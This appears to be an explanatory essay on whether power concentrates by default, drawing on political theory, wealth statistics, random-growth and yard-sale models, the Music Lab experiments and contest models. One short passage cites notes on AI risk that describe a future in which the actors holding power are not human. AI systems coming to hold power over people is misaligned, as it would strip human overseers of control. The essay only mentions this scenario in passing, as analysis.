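# Does Power Concentrate in Few Hands Unless Something Stops It?

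## What does it mean to say that power concentrates by default?

Power concentrates when a small part of a society gains more of the control over other people, or over the money, offices and weapons that give such control. According to an old argument in political theory and economics, this happens by default. Whoever has power can use it to get more, so the lead grows, and eventually a few people, families, firms or states have most of it, unless somebody has built something to prevent that. Economists have applied the argument to wealth, and sociologists to political parties and trade unions. How plausible the argument is depends a good deal on what "power", "concentrates" and "by default" mean.

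### Power over others, and what it rests on

The most widely used definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), who defined it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* as the probability that a person can carry out his will within a social relationship despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Because power is a probability, one person can have somewhat more of it than another. When two sides want incompatible things, more power for one means less for the other. If a landlord's chance of prevailing over the tenants rises from 50 to 70 percent, theirs falls from 50 to 30.

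Weber thought that almost any personal quality or circumstance could give somebody power, and kept a narrower term, *Herrschaft* (authority), for the probability that people will obey a specific command. A big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if its managers can give the other banks orders and expect obedience. So power can gather in a few hands without anyone holding an office or issuing a command.

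Philosophers call this "power over" and contrast it with "power to", the ability to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) lists Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt among those who put "power to" first; for Arendt, power was the human ability to act together. The historical sociologist Michael Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* draws a similar line between distributive power, which people exercise over others, and collective power, which they gain by cooperating. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010 while average lifespans doubled, and Mann counts this as an enormous increase in collective power. Collective power can grow however distributive power is divided. A factory owner and the workers may all be able to do far more than their grandparents could, even as the owner becomes more likely to win a dispute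 with the workers. The argument about concentration concerns power over others, so rising living standards do not refute it.

Mann traces power to four sources:

- Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and churches and political movements organise it.
- Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides.
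- Military power is organised physical violence.
- Political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre, which is the work of states.

Mann treats military power as separate from the state, though many theorists combine the two. G. William Domhoff gives Mann's reasons in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*: the earliest states had little military capability, most later ones did not control all the armed forces on their own territory, and generals sometimes overthrow governments. Domhoff also stresses that holders of one kind of power can turn it into another, as when money buys political influence or a religious leader raises an army.

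How far power concentrates depends a great deal on whether one kind of power can be converted into another. If wealth could buy only more wealth, the richest family in a country might face a general, a bishop and a president whom it could not buy. In *Power and Leadership*, the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam (2018) sees a long historical movement toward this kind of separation. Caesar held all four kinds of power at once, whereas in an idealised modern democracy a different group holds each. Bar-Yam admits that real countries fall short of the ideal, and cites the influence of wealth on politics in the United States, the economic role of political leaders in China and the rule of clerics in Iran. This compares an actual empire with an ideal democracy, so it is better evidence that different groups can hold the four kinds of power than that they generally do.

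The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to talk of shares of power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that power is a relation that exists only in action, so nobody can possess a quantity of it. Young is right that a probability of prevailing is not something people can own in amounts. But the things that raise that probability, such as money, soldiers, party offices and newspapers, do come in amounts, and researchers can count who has them. Any figure for "the share of power" is a share of one of these resources. Young also argued that domination continues in countries like the United States even though power is widely dispersed there. A society with no dominant few may therefore still treat many of its members badly.

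Weber's definition raises another problem. Guido Parietti argues in *On the Concept of Power* that most definitions of power reduce to a tautology, in which people have power if they can do something, meaning if they have the power to do it. If the powerful are by definition those who get their way, then "the powerful tend to get their way" is true whatever happens. To avoid this, a test has to measure initial power by something other than later success, such as wealth or troops in 1900, and then look at who had prevailed by 1920.

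### Concentration and persistence

Concentration is the share of all power or wealth that the top few hold, whoever they are. Persistence means that the same people, families, firms or states stay at the top over time. Concentration can be high even when persistence is low.

Suppose two countries each have ten families with 100 units of wealth between them. In every generation, two families hold 40 units each and the other eight hold 2.5 each. In one country, the same two families are rich for five generations. In the other, two new families become rich each generation, until every family has had one turn.

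| | Same two families on top | New pair each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top two in any generation | 80% | 80% |
| Rich families still rich one generation later | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-generation average of the luckiest family | 40 | 10 |
| Five-generation average of the unluckiest family | 2.5 | 10 |

Imagine two countries with ten families each, two of which are rich in every generation. In the first country the same two families stay rich, while in the second a different pair is rich each generation. The top share is the same in both, and in any single year the second country looks like an oligarchy, the rule of a few who hold far more power than everyone else. Over five generations, though, its families are exactly equal, because each has been rich once. Real societies lie somewhere between these two. If luck alone picked the two rich families each generation, a rich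 family would have a one in five chance of staying rich, so only a rate above 20 percent would be a sign that advantages last.

A committee led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, which South Africa commissioned during its G20 presidency, found that the richest 1 percent of people captured 41 percent of all new wealth between 2000 and 2024, while the poorest half captured 1 percent (Stiglitz, Abdenur and colleagues, 2025, *G20 Extraordinary Committee of Independent Experts on Global Inequality*). This raised the top 1 percent's share of total wealth only if they held less than 41 percent to begin with. The figures also don't show whether the richest people in 2024 were the same people as in 2000, or their heirs. As evidence of persistence, the committee reports that in most countries young people's prospects depend heavily on their parents' income and education.

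Power can also change hands without concentrating. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of informal notes on risks from AI, distinguishes concentration, in which a few actors hold most power, from a future in which many actors still hold power but none of them is human.

### Three claims and five premises

People who say that power concentrates may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that power helps its holder gain more power (feedback). A stronger claim is that the gaps between the strong and the weak therefore grow (widening). The strongest is that a small group ends up with nearly everything and keeps it (lock-in).

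Feedback, in which larger holdings bring larger gains, does not always increase the larger holder's share. Suppose Anna has 20 units of power and Ben has 10, which gives Anna 66.7 percent of the total. If Anna gains 3 units and Ben gains 2, there is feedback, but Anna's share falls to 65.7 percent. If they gain 2 and 1, her share stays the same. It rises only if she gains more than twice as much as Ben. If they gain 4 and 1, for example, it rises to 68.6 percent. The absolute gap grows in all three cases, so a widening gap in dollars or soldiers is weak evidence that the leader's share is growing.

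Widening does not imply lock-in. Anna's share might rise slowly to 70 percent and stop there, or it might reach 95 percent and last only until she dies and her five quarrelling children divide the estate.

To get all the way to lock-in, the argument needs five premises.

1. Power helps its holder to gain more. Wealth must buy influence, office must bring income, conquest must pay for the next conquest.
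2. The gain is at least proportional to what the holder already has. Economists speak of returns to scale: doubling a holding must at least double what it brings in next. If it brings in less than double, smaller rivals grow faster in percentage terms and close in.
3. Advantages outlast shocks and the death of their holders. Fortunes must survive wars, crashes and foolish heirs, and a regime must survive its founder.
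4. The weaker do not combine, catch up or leave. An alliance of the weak can outweigh the strongest, followers can copy a leader's techniques, and subjects can sometimes walk away.
5. The winners stay few and united. Rulers who fall out with one another may look for allies lower down and pay for them with rights or land.

Feedback needs only premise 1. Widening needs premises 1 and 2 and part of premise 4, because imitation can close a gap however much the leader invests. Exact proportionality is a borderline case in which shares change only by luck. Lock-in needs all five premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 percent. But the premises will tend to hold or fail together, because winners who stay united can more easily stop the weaker from combining, and a fortune that survives its founder has longer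 to grow.

### Who has made the argument

In 1911 the German-born sociologist Robert Michels gave the idea that power concentrates by default its most famous name, the iron law of oligarchy. He argued that in any large enough group, power and resources inevitably end up with a few people.

Stiglitz describes a vicious loop in which economic inequality produces political inequality, which produces more economic inequality. The Institute for New Economic Thinking quoted him on this in 2012, and he put it the same way that year in *The price of inequality*, an interview with The Christian Science Monitor. The G20 committee's report is more guarded. According to the report, inequality is a policy choice, and how far wealth turns into political influence depends on rules about campaign contributions, lobbying careers and media ownership. The vicious cycles arise "in the absence of strong public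 action". Stiglitz and his colleagues therefore think that economic and political inequality reinforce each other and that inequality widens under bad rules, but they do not think it inevitably becomes locked in.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2025 that economies of scale let large actors outgrow small ones, which supports premise 2. The economist Freddie Papazyan makes the strongest claim, in *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025). In Papazyan's mathematical model, family lines compete for resources by building up power. Without intervention, a large society ends up ruled by a few or by one, though a small society can stay equal. Papazyan concludes that today's trends "will not self-correct". Papazyan also stresses that de jure power, which law grants, differs from de facto power, which people hold through money, force or organisation. De facto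 power can concentrate while the constitution stays the same.

### What "by default" leaves out

Michels thought that rule by a few was inevitable in any large enough group, whatever safeguards its members adopted. Stiglitz and Papazyan make a weaker claim, that power concentrates by default, meaning where deliberate counterweights are absent. A deliberate counterweight is a rule, institution or organised practice that people set up to limit the powerful, such as a court, an election, a wealth tax or a custom of ridiculing would-be chiefs. Power is also held back by undesigned limits, which nobody set up for that purpose, such as distance, death, quarrels among the winners and the spread of techniques to rivals.

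The forum notes on AI list both deliberate and unplanned checks on power. Laws and elections are deliberate. Others are mostly unplanned, such as the division of capital and armed force among several people, which lets each resist the others, and the tendency of truth to be more convincing than lies. The notes also distinguish concentration that somebody consciously seeks from concentration that nobody intends. "By default" covers both, since the default includes people's ambition but excludes measures designed to prevent concentration.

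The claim that power concentrates "unless something stops it" risks being circular. If "something" includes distance, death and bad luck, the claim is empty, because wherever power has not concentrated, something must have stopped it. Limiting the exception to deliberate counterweights gives the claim content, provided its defenders do not find a counterweight after the fact in every society that stayed equal.

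The claim that power concentrates by default can easily become untestable if every limit on power counts as a counterweight. Domhoff cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm for the view that early groups disciplined would-be dominators with gossip, scorn, shunning and, if necessary, assassination. He also takes from Mann the observation that people could move to another group and leave an aspiring ruler without followers. Scorn is a deliberate counterweight, whereas open land that people can move to is a limit nobody designed. Someone defending the claim could call both of them counterweights, count every equal band as confirmation, and explain every unequal kingdom by saying that its counterweights were too weak.

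The remedy is to identify counterweights independently of the result. There should be a law, an office or a recognised custom, in place before the outcome that it supposedly explains, and some sign that people kept it up in order to restrain the powerful. With that rule in force, several findings would tell against the default claim:

- Power stays dispersed for generations in places where researchers looked for a deliberate counterweight and found none.
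- People abolish a counterweight and the share of the top few does not rise.
- The top share falls, and undesigned limits account for the fall.
- The top share stays high, but the names at the top change about as fast as chance would change them. This would leave concentration standing and defeat lock-in.

Twentieth-century inequality shows why such a rule is useful and why it is hard to apply. Stiglitz and colleagues report that inequality in the advanced countries rose in early industrialisation, fell during the Second World War and the two decades after it, and then rose markedly. They link the later rise to restrictions on trade unions, weaker competition policy and lower effective taxes on corporations and the richest. Those changes can be dated independently of inequality, so the explanation can be tested. But they also list new technology, globalisation and the move from manufacturing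 to services among the forces that shape inequality, and timing alone cannot separate the effects of these forces from those of policy. The wartime fall is a further difficulty, because governments did not fight the war to reduce inequality. To the extent that the war itself reduced inequality, it was an undesigned limit.

Counterweights such as unions, parliaments and constitutions come from people who already had some power and feared losing it. If threatened groups regularly build them, then building them is part of how societies behave by default, and a world without counterweights can be modeled but has seldom existed. The wealthy can also influence the rules, and the committee thinks they have done so over the last three decades. So the claim that power concentrates by default matters in practice only if counterweights tend to come too late, or prove too weak, to check the concentration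 they are built against.

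## Does an early lead grow by itself?

Suppose that there are no deliberate counterweights, nobody fights, and every person, firm or state uses what it has to get more. Whether an early lead then grows depends on returns to scale, the second of the five premises, and on luck, which can concentrate holdings even when size gives no advantage.

### Returns to scale

If an actor that holds x gains each year an amount proportional to x to the power p, the exponent p measures returns to scale. Doubling x multiplies the yearly gain by 1.87 when p is 0.9, by 2 when p is 1, and by 2.14 when p is 1.1.

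When p is below 1, percentage growth (the gain divided by x) falls with size, so the ratio between a bigger and a smaller actor shrinks. When p is above 1, percentage growth rises with size and the ratio keeps rising. At p = 1, the ratio stays where it started.

Take a firm twice the size of its rival, and let the rival start out growing by 5 percent a year.

| p | Larger firm's growth at the start | Lead after 50 years | Lead after 100 years |
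|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 1.75 to 1 | 1.60 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 5.4% | 2.55 to 1 | 4.21 to 1 |

Growth of 4.7 percent and 5.4 percent would be hard to tell apart from a few years of noisy accounts, yet after a century the lead has shrunk at the lower rate and more than doubled at the higher one. If p stayed at 1.1, the larger firm's holdings would become infinite in year 187, while the smaller firm's would still be finite. Real holdings can't become infinite, so p can exceed 1 only until the leader runs short of customers, land or people to hire.

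Diminishing returns gradually erase a head start, but not an advantage that comes from greater ability. If p is 0.9 and one firm always gets 5 percent more than its rival from the same holdings, the ratio of its holdings to its rival's approaches 1.05 to the tenth power, or about 1.63, whichever firm led at the start.

Vitalik Buterin argues that, because of economies of scale, an actor with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, which means p is above 1. He credits two forces with keeping the strongest from pulling away in the past. One is diseconomies of scale, as big organisations lose effort to internal conflict, slow communication and distance. The other is diffusion, the spread of techniques, ideas and people from leaders to those behind them.

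Diseconomies of scale lower p. Diffusion adds to the follower's growth, so it can keep a lead from growing even while p stays above 1. With p at 1.1 and a 2 to 1 lead, the follower needs about 0.36 percentage points of extra growth a year from copying to keep the ratio constant. At 4 to 1 it needs about 0.74 points. So a modest flow of ideas can offset modest economies of scale if it increases as the gap widens. Buterin thinks that newer technology is weakening both forces. The argument includes reasons to believe that p exceeds 1, but no measurement of p. One place to look for a measurement is the returns that investors earn on large and small fortunes.

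### Concentration by luck

In the next case, p is exactly 1, so size gives no advantage, but growth depends partly on chance. Everybody starts with the same amount. Each year, each person's holdings grow by the same average percentage, plus or minus a random shock with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The French engineer Robert Gibrat described this kind of growth in 1931, and economists call it Gibrat growth.

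Because the shocks multiply, their logarithms add up, and the standard deviation of the logarithms after t years is 0.2√t. The holdings then follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve and the holdings themselves have a long tail of very large fortunes. The share of the top 1 percent is Φ(0.2√t − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z and 2.33 is the cut-off for its top 1 percent. That share is about 9 percent after 25 years, 37 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 400. After 100 years, the median person has 14 percent of the average.

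Nobody in this imaginary society is cleverer or better connected than anybody else, yet the people on top also tend to stay there because nothing undoes their past good luck. The correlation between people's (log) holdings in year 100 and year 125 is 0.89. So the fact that the same people stay on top is poor evidence that they are protecting their position.

How fast wealth concentrates depends heavily on the size of the shocks. A 20 percent shock is roughly a typical yearly swing in a stock-market index. With 10 percent shocks, concentration takes four times as long, so the top 1 percent need 400 years instead of 100 to reach 37 percent of the wealth. For comparison, the top 1 percent of American households held 29.9 percent of household wealth in 1989 and 35.5 percent in 2013, according to figures in a review by Greenberg and Gao (2023), *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*.

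Under pure Gibrat growth, the distribution never settles into a stable shape, whereas real distributions of wealth and income have a fairly regular shape at the top. The Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto noticed in 1897 that the number of people with incomes above some level falls as a power of that level. If the exponent, now usually written α, is 1.5, there is one person above ten million for every 32 above one million. A lower α means more inequality. The top 1 percent hold 10 percent of the total when α is 2 and about 22 percent when α is 1.5.

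Three papers did much to explain how random growth can produce this pattern. D. G. Champernowne's *A Model of Income Distribution* (1953) models incomes that rise and fall by random percentages above a lowest bracket. Harry Kesten's *Random difference equations and renewal theory for products of random matrices* (1973) studies quantities that are repeatedly multiplied by one random number and then added to another. Xavier Gabaix's *Zipf's Law for Cities* (1999) applies random growth with a floor to city sizes.

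In all of these processes, something keeps pulling people back toward the middle. Luck spreads fortunes out and this pull narrows the spread until the two balance. To get far above the average, a person needs one lucky run after another before the pull brings them back. Roughly the same fraction of the people who reach any level go on to double it, and this constant fraction defines a Pareto distribution.

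The returning force can take several forms. Each row below adds one rule to Gibrat growth with 20 percent shocks.

| Rule | Long-run share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% |
| Nobody falls below a third of the average | About 22% |
| One person in 50 dies each year, and newcomers share the estates equally | About 20% |
| Everyone pays 1% of their holdings a year, shared out equally | About 27% |

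These figures are sensitive to the details. If the floor is a tenth of the average instead of a third, the top 1 percent end up with 63 percent. Death limits concentration only if it breaks fortunes up. If a single heir inherits everything, the fortune stays whole and concentration continues.

The default claim is therefore hard to judge without knowing about inheritance. Ruin can also undo an early lead. In *A Model of Wealth Accumulation*, Gibaud and Weibull (2018) let pairs of people repeatedly choose whether to share a gain or fight over it, and let chance occasionally wipe out someone's entire fortune. They proved that the distribution of wealth then tends toward the same final state from any starting point, so an early lead eventually disappears. In their model, though, gains don't increase with wealth, so ruin has less to offset than it would under Gibrat growth.

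### Fair bets that end with one owner

In Gibrat growth nobody's gain is anybody's loss. Physicists who study economies have a model in which every gain is a loss for somebody else, and it concentrates wealth even more completely. Anirban Chakraborti proposed it in 2002, and it soon acquired the name "yard-sale model". Its rules, in the version of Börgers and Greengard (2023), *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, are short:

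1. Pick two people at random.
2. Set the stake at some fraction of the poorer person's wealth.
3. Toss a fair coin, and give the stake to the winner.
4. Repeat with another random pair.

The stake represents the mistakes people make in ordinary trade, such as paying a little too much for a second-hand table. Suppose one person has 80 and the other 20, and the stake is a fifth of the poorer person's wealth, or 4. If the poorer person loses, they have 16 left and the next stake is 3.2, so winning it brings them only to 19.2. One loss and one win, in either order, cost the poorer person 4 percent of their wealth, and ten of each cost about a third.

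Even so, every bet is fair, and the poorer person's expected wealth always stays at 20. Over time, more and more of that average comes from a small chance of ending up with a great deal. The richer person can also survive a longer run of losses, which is how *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) explains why fair bets favour the rich.

Eventually one person owns everything. A short proof uses the fact that each person's expected future share always equals their present share. Mathematicians have shown that any such quantity that stays between 0 and 1 must settle at some value. Shares can't settle while two people still have something to bet with each other, so they settle only when one person has it all. A person's chance of becoming the final owner therefore equals their starting share, which is 80 percent for the richer person in the example and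 20 percent for the poorer. An early lead makes a person more likely to win but not certain to, and the final result is permanent. Börgers and Greengard note that staking less does not change these odds.

Their own proof also covers bets that favour the richer side. They add up the squares of everybody's shares, which gives 1 when one person owns everything and less otherwise. In the example the sum starts at 0.68. After the first bet it is either 0.7312 or 0.6352, which averages 0.6832. The increase of 0.0032 is twice the square of the stake, which is 0.04 of the total. Every bet raises the expected sum by at least twice the square of its stake. Since the sum can never exceed 1, the stakes must shrink toward nothing, which happens only as one person comes to own everything.

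When people can trade only with their neighbours, there is more than one winner. Greenberg and Gao describe a yard-sale model on a network that ends with several locally rich people. Santalla, Koroutchev and colleagues (2019) found something similar in *Power Accretion in Social Systems*. They simulated people arranged in a ring, where a person's chance of winning a bet was proportional to their power. About a third of the people kept nearly all the power, because each of them had powerless neighbours on both sides and no strong rival within reach. In such a society, distance limits concentration without anyone planning it, though most people still end up with almost nothing.

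### The threshold for oligarchy

Boghosian and colleagues added two features to the yard-sale model. The first is redistribution, a flat tax on wealth at rate χ whose proceeds are divided equally among everybody. The second is a wealth advantage, ζ, which biases the coin toward the richer side in proportion to the difference in wealth. It represents advantages such as the lower interest rates that banks offer rich borrowers.

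If the redistribution rate χ is at least as large as the advantage ζ, no tiny group holds a sizeable part of the wealth. If the advantage is larger, a vanishingly small part of the population, the oligarchy, holds a share of the wealth equal to 1 − χ/ζ. With an advantage of 5, the oligarchy holds 20 percent of the wealth when the redistribution rate is 4 and 60 percent when it is 2.

This threshold applies to the tiny group at the very top. Börgers and Greengard point out that any flat wealth tax, however small, stops one person from owning everything, because it guarantees everybody a minimum. The outcome also depends heavily on how wealth helps its owner. In an earlier model by Cristian Moukarzel and others, the richer trader has the same edge however small the wealth gap. When the odds in that model cross a critical point, the economy goes straight to a single owner.

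Bets that favour the poor can also prevent concentration. The advantage has to offset the wealth a person loses when wins and losses alternate. If the stake is 20 percent of the poorer person's wealth, the poorer side must win about 55 percent of the time, according to a formula from Moukarzel and colleagues in Greenberg and Gao's review. *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025) uses a similar advantage. The review reports that income taxes alone don't prevent the one-owner outcome. In the yard-sale model, people's gains shrink as wealth concentrates, leaving less and less income to tax.

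### How well the model fits

Li, Boghosian and Li (2016), in *The Affine Wealth Model*, added debt to the model because about 11 percent of American households owe more than they own. They then fitted χ, ζ and the debt limit to the distribution of wealth in ten surveys of American families from 1989 to 2016, after adding the people on Forbes magazine's list of the 400 richest. The average error was below 0.16 percent. In every fit, the advantage exceeded redistribution, and the oligarchy's share was between 22 and 32 percent.

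The fit is close for a model with only three adjustable numbers, but it is better evidence about the shape of the distribution than about what produced it. Li and colleagues inferred redistribution and advantage from the distribution instead of measuring them, and acknowledge that raising one has much the same effect as lowering the other. They also assumed that the economy had reached a steady state in each survey year, although measured inequality rose over the period.

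The oligarchy's share of wealth is especially uncertain. For 2013, it was 8 percent in the version of the model without debt and about 30 percent in the version with debt. The 400 people on the Forbes list had about $2 trillion that year, roughly 3 percent of American household wealth. A group holding 30 percent would have to include many thousands of families, so the model's "vanishingly small" oligarchy is an idealisation of a much larger class.

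Polk and Boghosian's *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) repeated the exercise for 14 European countries. Average errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.48 percent, and in many countries much of the error was among the very rich. All 14 were close to the threshold, and in 13 of them the advantage (ζ) was slightly larger than redistribution (χ). But the fitted redistribution rate for Slovenia is almost 13 times that of neighbouring Austria, and nothing in the two countries' tax and welfare systems suggests a difference of that size. The ratio of χ to ζ may therefore be informative about a country, but the separate values probably aren't.

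Economists have objected to this kind of model for two decades. Paul Ormerod and three other economists, all sympathetic to the physicists' project, argued in *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006) that industrial economies get their income from production, so a model containing only exchange can't realistically describe how that income arises. *Kinetic models of immediate exchange* (2015) offers a partial reply. If production and consumption work the same way for everybody, a change of variables removes them from the equations and leaves the exchange model. The reply fails where people differ a lot in what they produce and consume, as factory owners and people who own nothing do, so it leaves out much of what matters here.

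People in the yard-sale model also don't earn wages, save or turn down bad deals. Greenberg and Gao observe that a yard-sale bet has an expected gain of zero, which gives nobody a strong reason to refuse it but gives a cautious person no reason to accept it. Real people trade because both sides expect to benefit. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) grants that these models leave out much of economic life, but argues that prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, could give them a better foundation.

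Thomas Lux, another of the 2006 critics, replaced random bets with trade in a market. In *Emergent Statistical Wealth Distributions in Simple Monetary Exchange Models*, he reports that giving some traders market power increased inequality but was not enough to produce a Pareto tail. Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, found that the physicists still knew too little of the economic literature and were weak in their statistics.

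These objections mainly apply to the model as an account of how people actually become rich. Mathematically, repeated gains and losses in proportion to wealth will still concentrate it, even when nobody cheats and the odds are even. But a good fit to the data doesn't show how much real inequality arises this way.

### When success attracts success

Leads can also grow because people choose what others have already chosen. They follow popular accounts, join big parties and buy the products their friends own. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, a term from Robert Merton's essay on how famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones.

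The simplest model is an urn with one red and one blue ball, named after the mathematician George Pólya. A ball is drawn at random, then put back with another of the same colour. Red's chance of gaining the next ball equals its share of the urn, so reinforcement is linear. After many draws the shares settle at values determined by luck, mostly in the early draws. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 20 percent chance that one colour ends up with more than 90 percent of the balls. Starting from ten of each, there is a more than 90 percent chance that red's final share is between 30 and 70 percent. A lead gained while the urn holds few balls can last for ever, but the other colour never disappears.

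*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), by the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, models a similar process on the web. Each new page links to existing pages with a probability proportional to the number of links they already have. This rule, called preferential attachment, produces a few pages with a huge number of links and many with hardly any. Early pages keep an advantage, but even the most popular page's share of all links shrinks as new pages arrive.

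The result changes if reinforcement is more than proportional. Suppose red has 60 percent of the balls, and the chance of gaining the next one is proportional to the square of a colour's share. Red's chance is then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent. When its share reaches 70 percent, its chance is 84 percent. After some point one colour wins every draw. This happens with any exponent above 1, including 1.1, although it may take a very long time. With an exponent below 1, the shares drift back toward equality. The dividing line is also 1 for growth without chance, where p above 1 sends the larger firm's holdings to infinity while its rival's are still finite.

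Luck still partly decides which colour gets the monopoly. Without luck, the monopoly goes to whoever was ahead. Karataieva, Koshmanenko and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Mean field model of a game for power* for a conflict in which a player's percentage growth rises with their share of power. In one example with ten players, the winner began with only a seventh more power than the runner-up.

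A society's history happens only once, so it is difficult to tell whether a leader was lucky or better. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, then at Columbia University, got around this by running the same market several times. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

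In the first experiment, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192 people, visitors to the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more visible. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the inequality was greater in the second.

Different songs also won in different worlds. A song's quality was measured by its downloads in the independent group. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (Watts, 2007) gives the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50 percent chance of finishing in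 the top five for success.

Music Lab is much stronger evidence that early luck can produce lasting differences than any single market is, because its worlds had the same songs and randomly assigned visitors. But no song drove out all the others, so the feedback was too weak, or the market too short-lived, to create a monopoly. Downloads were also free, and a song's popularity didn't provide a way to hinder its rivals, as the power of a dominant firm or ruling party can.

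In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then tested whether a false lead would also grow, using 12,207 participants. They let some worlds develop normally, then reversed the displayed rankings so that the least popular song appeared the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became partly true, because visitors downloaded what they believed others had liked. The very best songs regained their popularity in the long run, and visitors in the reversed worlds downloaded fewer songs overall.

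## Who pulls ahead when rivals fight over the same prize?

In most of the models so far, holdings grow through investment, luck or popularity, and nobody decides how hard to fight. Economists use the word "contest" for a struggle in which each side can use money, soldiers or time to improve its chances, and this effort produces nothing except a better chance of winning. Two parties may want the same office, two armies the same province, or two lobbies opposite clauses in the same law. Contests can make the strong stronger or weaker, depending mainly on how reliably strength wins and what the winner takes.

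### Turning strength into a chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's strength into its probability of winning. The ratio form raises each side's strength to some power m and divides by the sum for all the rivals. With two sides of strength x and y, the first side's chance is

x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent m measures decisiveness, meaning how strongly an advantage raises the probability of winning. At m = 0, both sides have an even chance of winning, however strong they are. A side that is twice as strong as its rival wins 59 percent of the time when m is 0.5, 67 percent when m is 1, 80 percent when m is 2 and 94 percent when m is 4. Only the ratio of the two sides' strengths matters, so 2,000 soldiers against 1,000 have the same odds as 200,000 against 100,000.

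The difference form uses exponentials, so that only the gap matters:

e^(λx) / (e^(λx) + e^(λy)).

Here λ (lambda) has the same role as m. When λ is 4, a lead of half a unit gives an 88 percent chance of winning and a lead of one unit gives 98 percent, whether the two sides hold 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. A side with no strength is certain to lose to an armed one in the ratio form but keeps a small chance in the difference form. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the difference form in 1989, and both forms are now standard.

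The choice between them and the value of the exponent both matter a great deal below, but there is little evidence to settle either. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, looked for clear empirical evidence about contest functions in war and found none. They cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that an army twice its opponent's size almost never lost. That would put m at around 4 or higher, but it is one soldier's judgement about Napoleonic battles and is no guide to elections or lawsuits.

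### Why the poorer side may fight harder

In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argued that poorer rivals often narrow the gap with richer ones, because they put a larger share of what they have into fighting.

In Hirshleifer's model, each side splits its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pot, and the fighting determines how they divide it. In the simplest version, m is 1, which means each side's share of the pot equals its share of the total resources put into fighting. Suppose one side has 60 and the other has 40. Neither side can do better by changing only its own choice when both put 25 into fighting, which is 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 63 percent of the poorer side's. The remaining 50 goes into the pot and each side takes half, so the richer side loses its lead.

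The poorer side fights harder because it has less to lose from a smaller pot. Moving one unit from production to fighting shrinks the pot by one, and each side bears that loss in proportion to its share. A side that gets 40 percent of the pot loses 0.4, while a side that gets 60 percent loses 0.6. The side with the smaller share therefore increases its effort until the shares are even.

The poorer side can keep up only while it has enough to spend. When m is 1, it keeps up until its rival is three times as rich. If the richer side starts with 80 and the poorer side with 20, the poorer side spends all 20 on fighting. The richer side spends about 25 and takes 55 percent of the pot, so the gap between them is much smaller than it was at the start.

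Higher decisiveness weakens the effect and eventually reverses it. With the same 80 and 20, the richer side takes 70 percent of the pot when m is 2, 79 percent when m is 3 and 85 percent when m is 4. It exceeds its starting share of 80 percent only in the last case. So a contest over income can shrink a lead even when strength matters a lot.

This result depends on the loser keeping its land, workers and machines, so that the poorer side has its 20 again next year however badly it does this year.

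### When conquest pays

Dziubiński and colleagues model a contest in which one ruler can end up with everything. Each ruler controls a kingdom and its resources, and a network shows which kingdoms share a border. The rulers take turns in random order, choosing either peace or an attack on one or more neighbours in sequence. An attacker fights with all its resources. The winner takes the loser's whole kingdom, including its borders, and the loser drops out. The game ends when every remaining ruler chooses peace or only one is left.

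If a ruler with 20 units of resources attacks a ruler with 10 and the winner takes everything, the attacker ends up with either 30 or nothing. With an 80 percent chance of winning, the attacker averages 24, a gain of 4. A technology of war is called "rich rewarding" when the richer side gains on average from a fight, and "poor rewarding" when the poorer side does. In the ratio form, where each side's chance of winning is proportional to its resources raised to the power m, the technology is rich rewarding when m is above 1 and poor rewarding when m is below 1.

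The same threshold determines whether a ruler should attack now or wait. Suppose three kingdoms have 10 each. One ruler can attack the other two in turn, or wait for them to fight each other and then face the winner, who has 20.

| m | Chance that 20 beats 10 | Average holding of the ruler with 20 after the war | Three equal kingdoms: chance of winning everything by attacking both | By waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
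| 0.5 | 59% | 17.6 | 29% | 41% |
| 1 | 67% | 20 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 24 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 28.2 | 47% | 6% |

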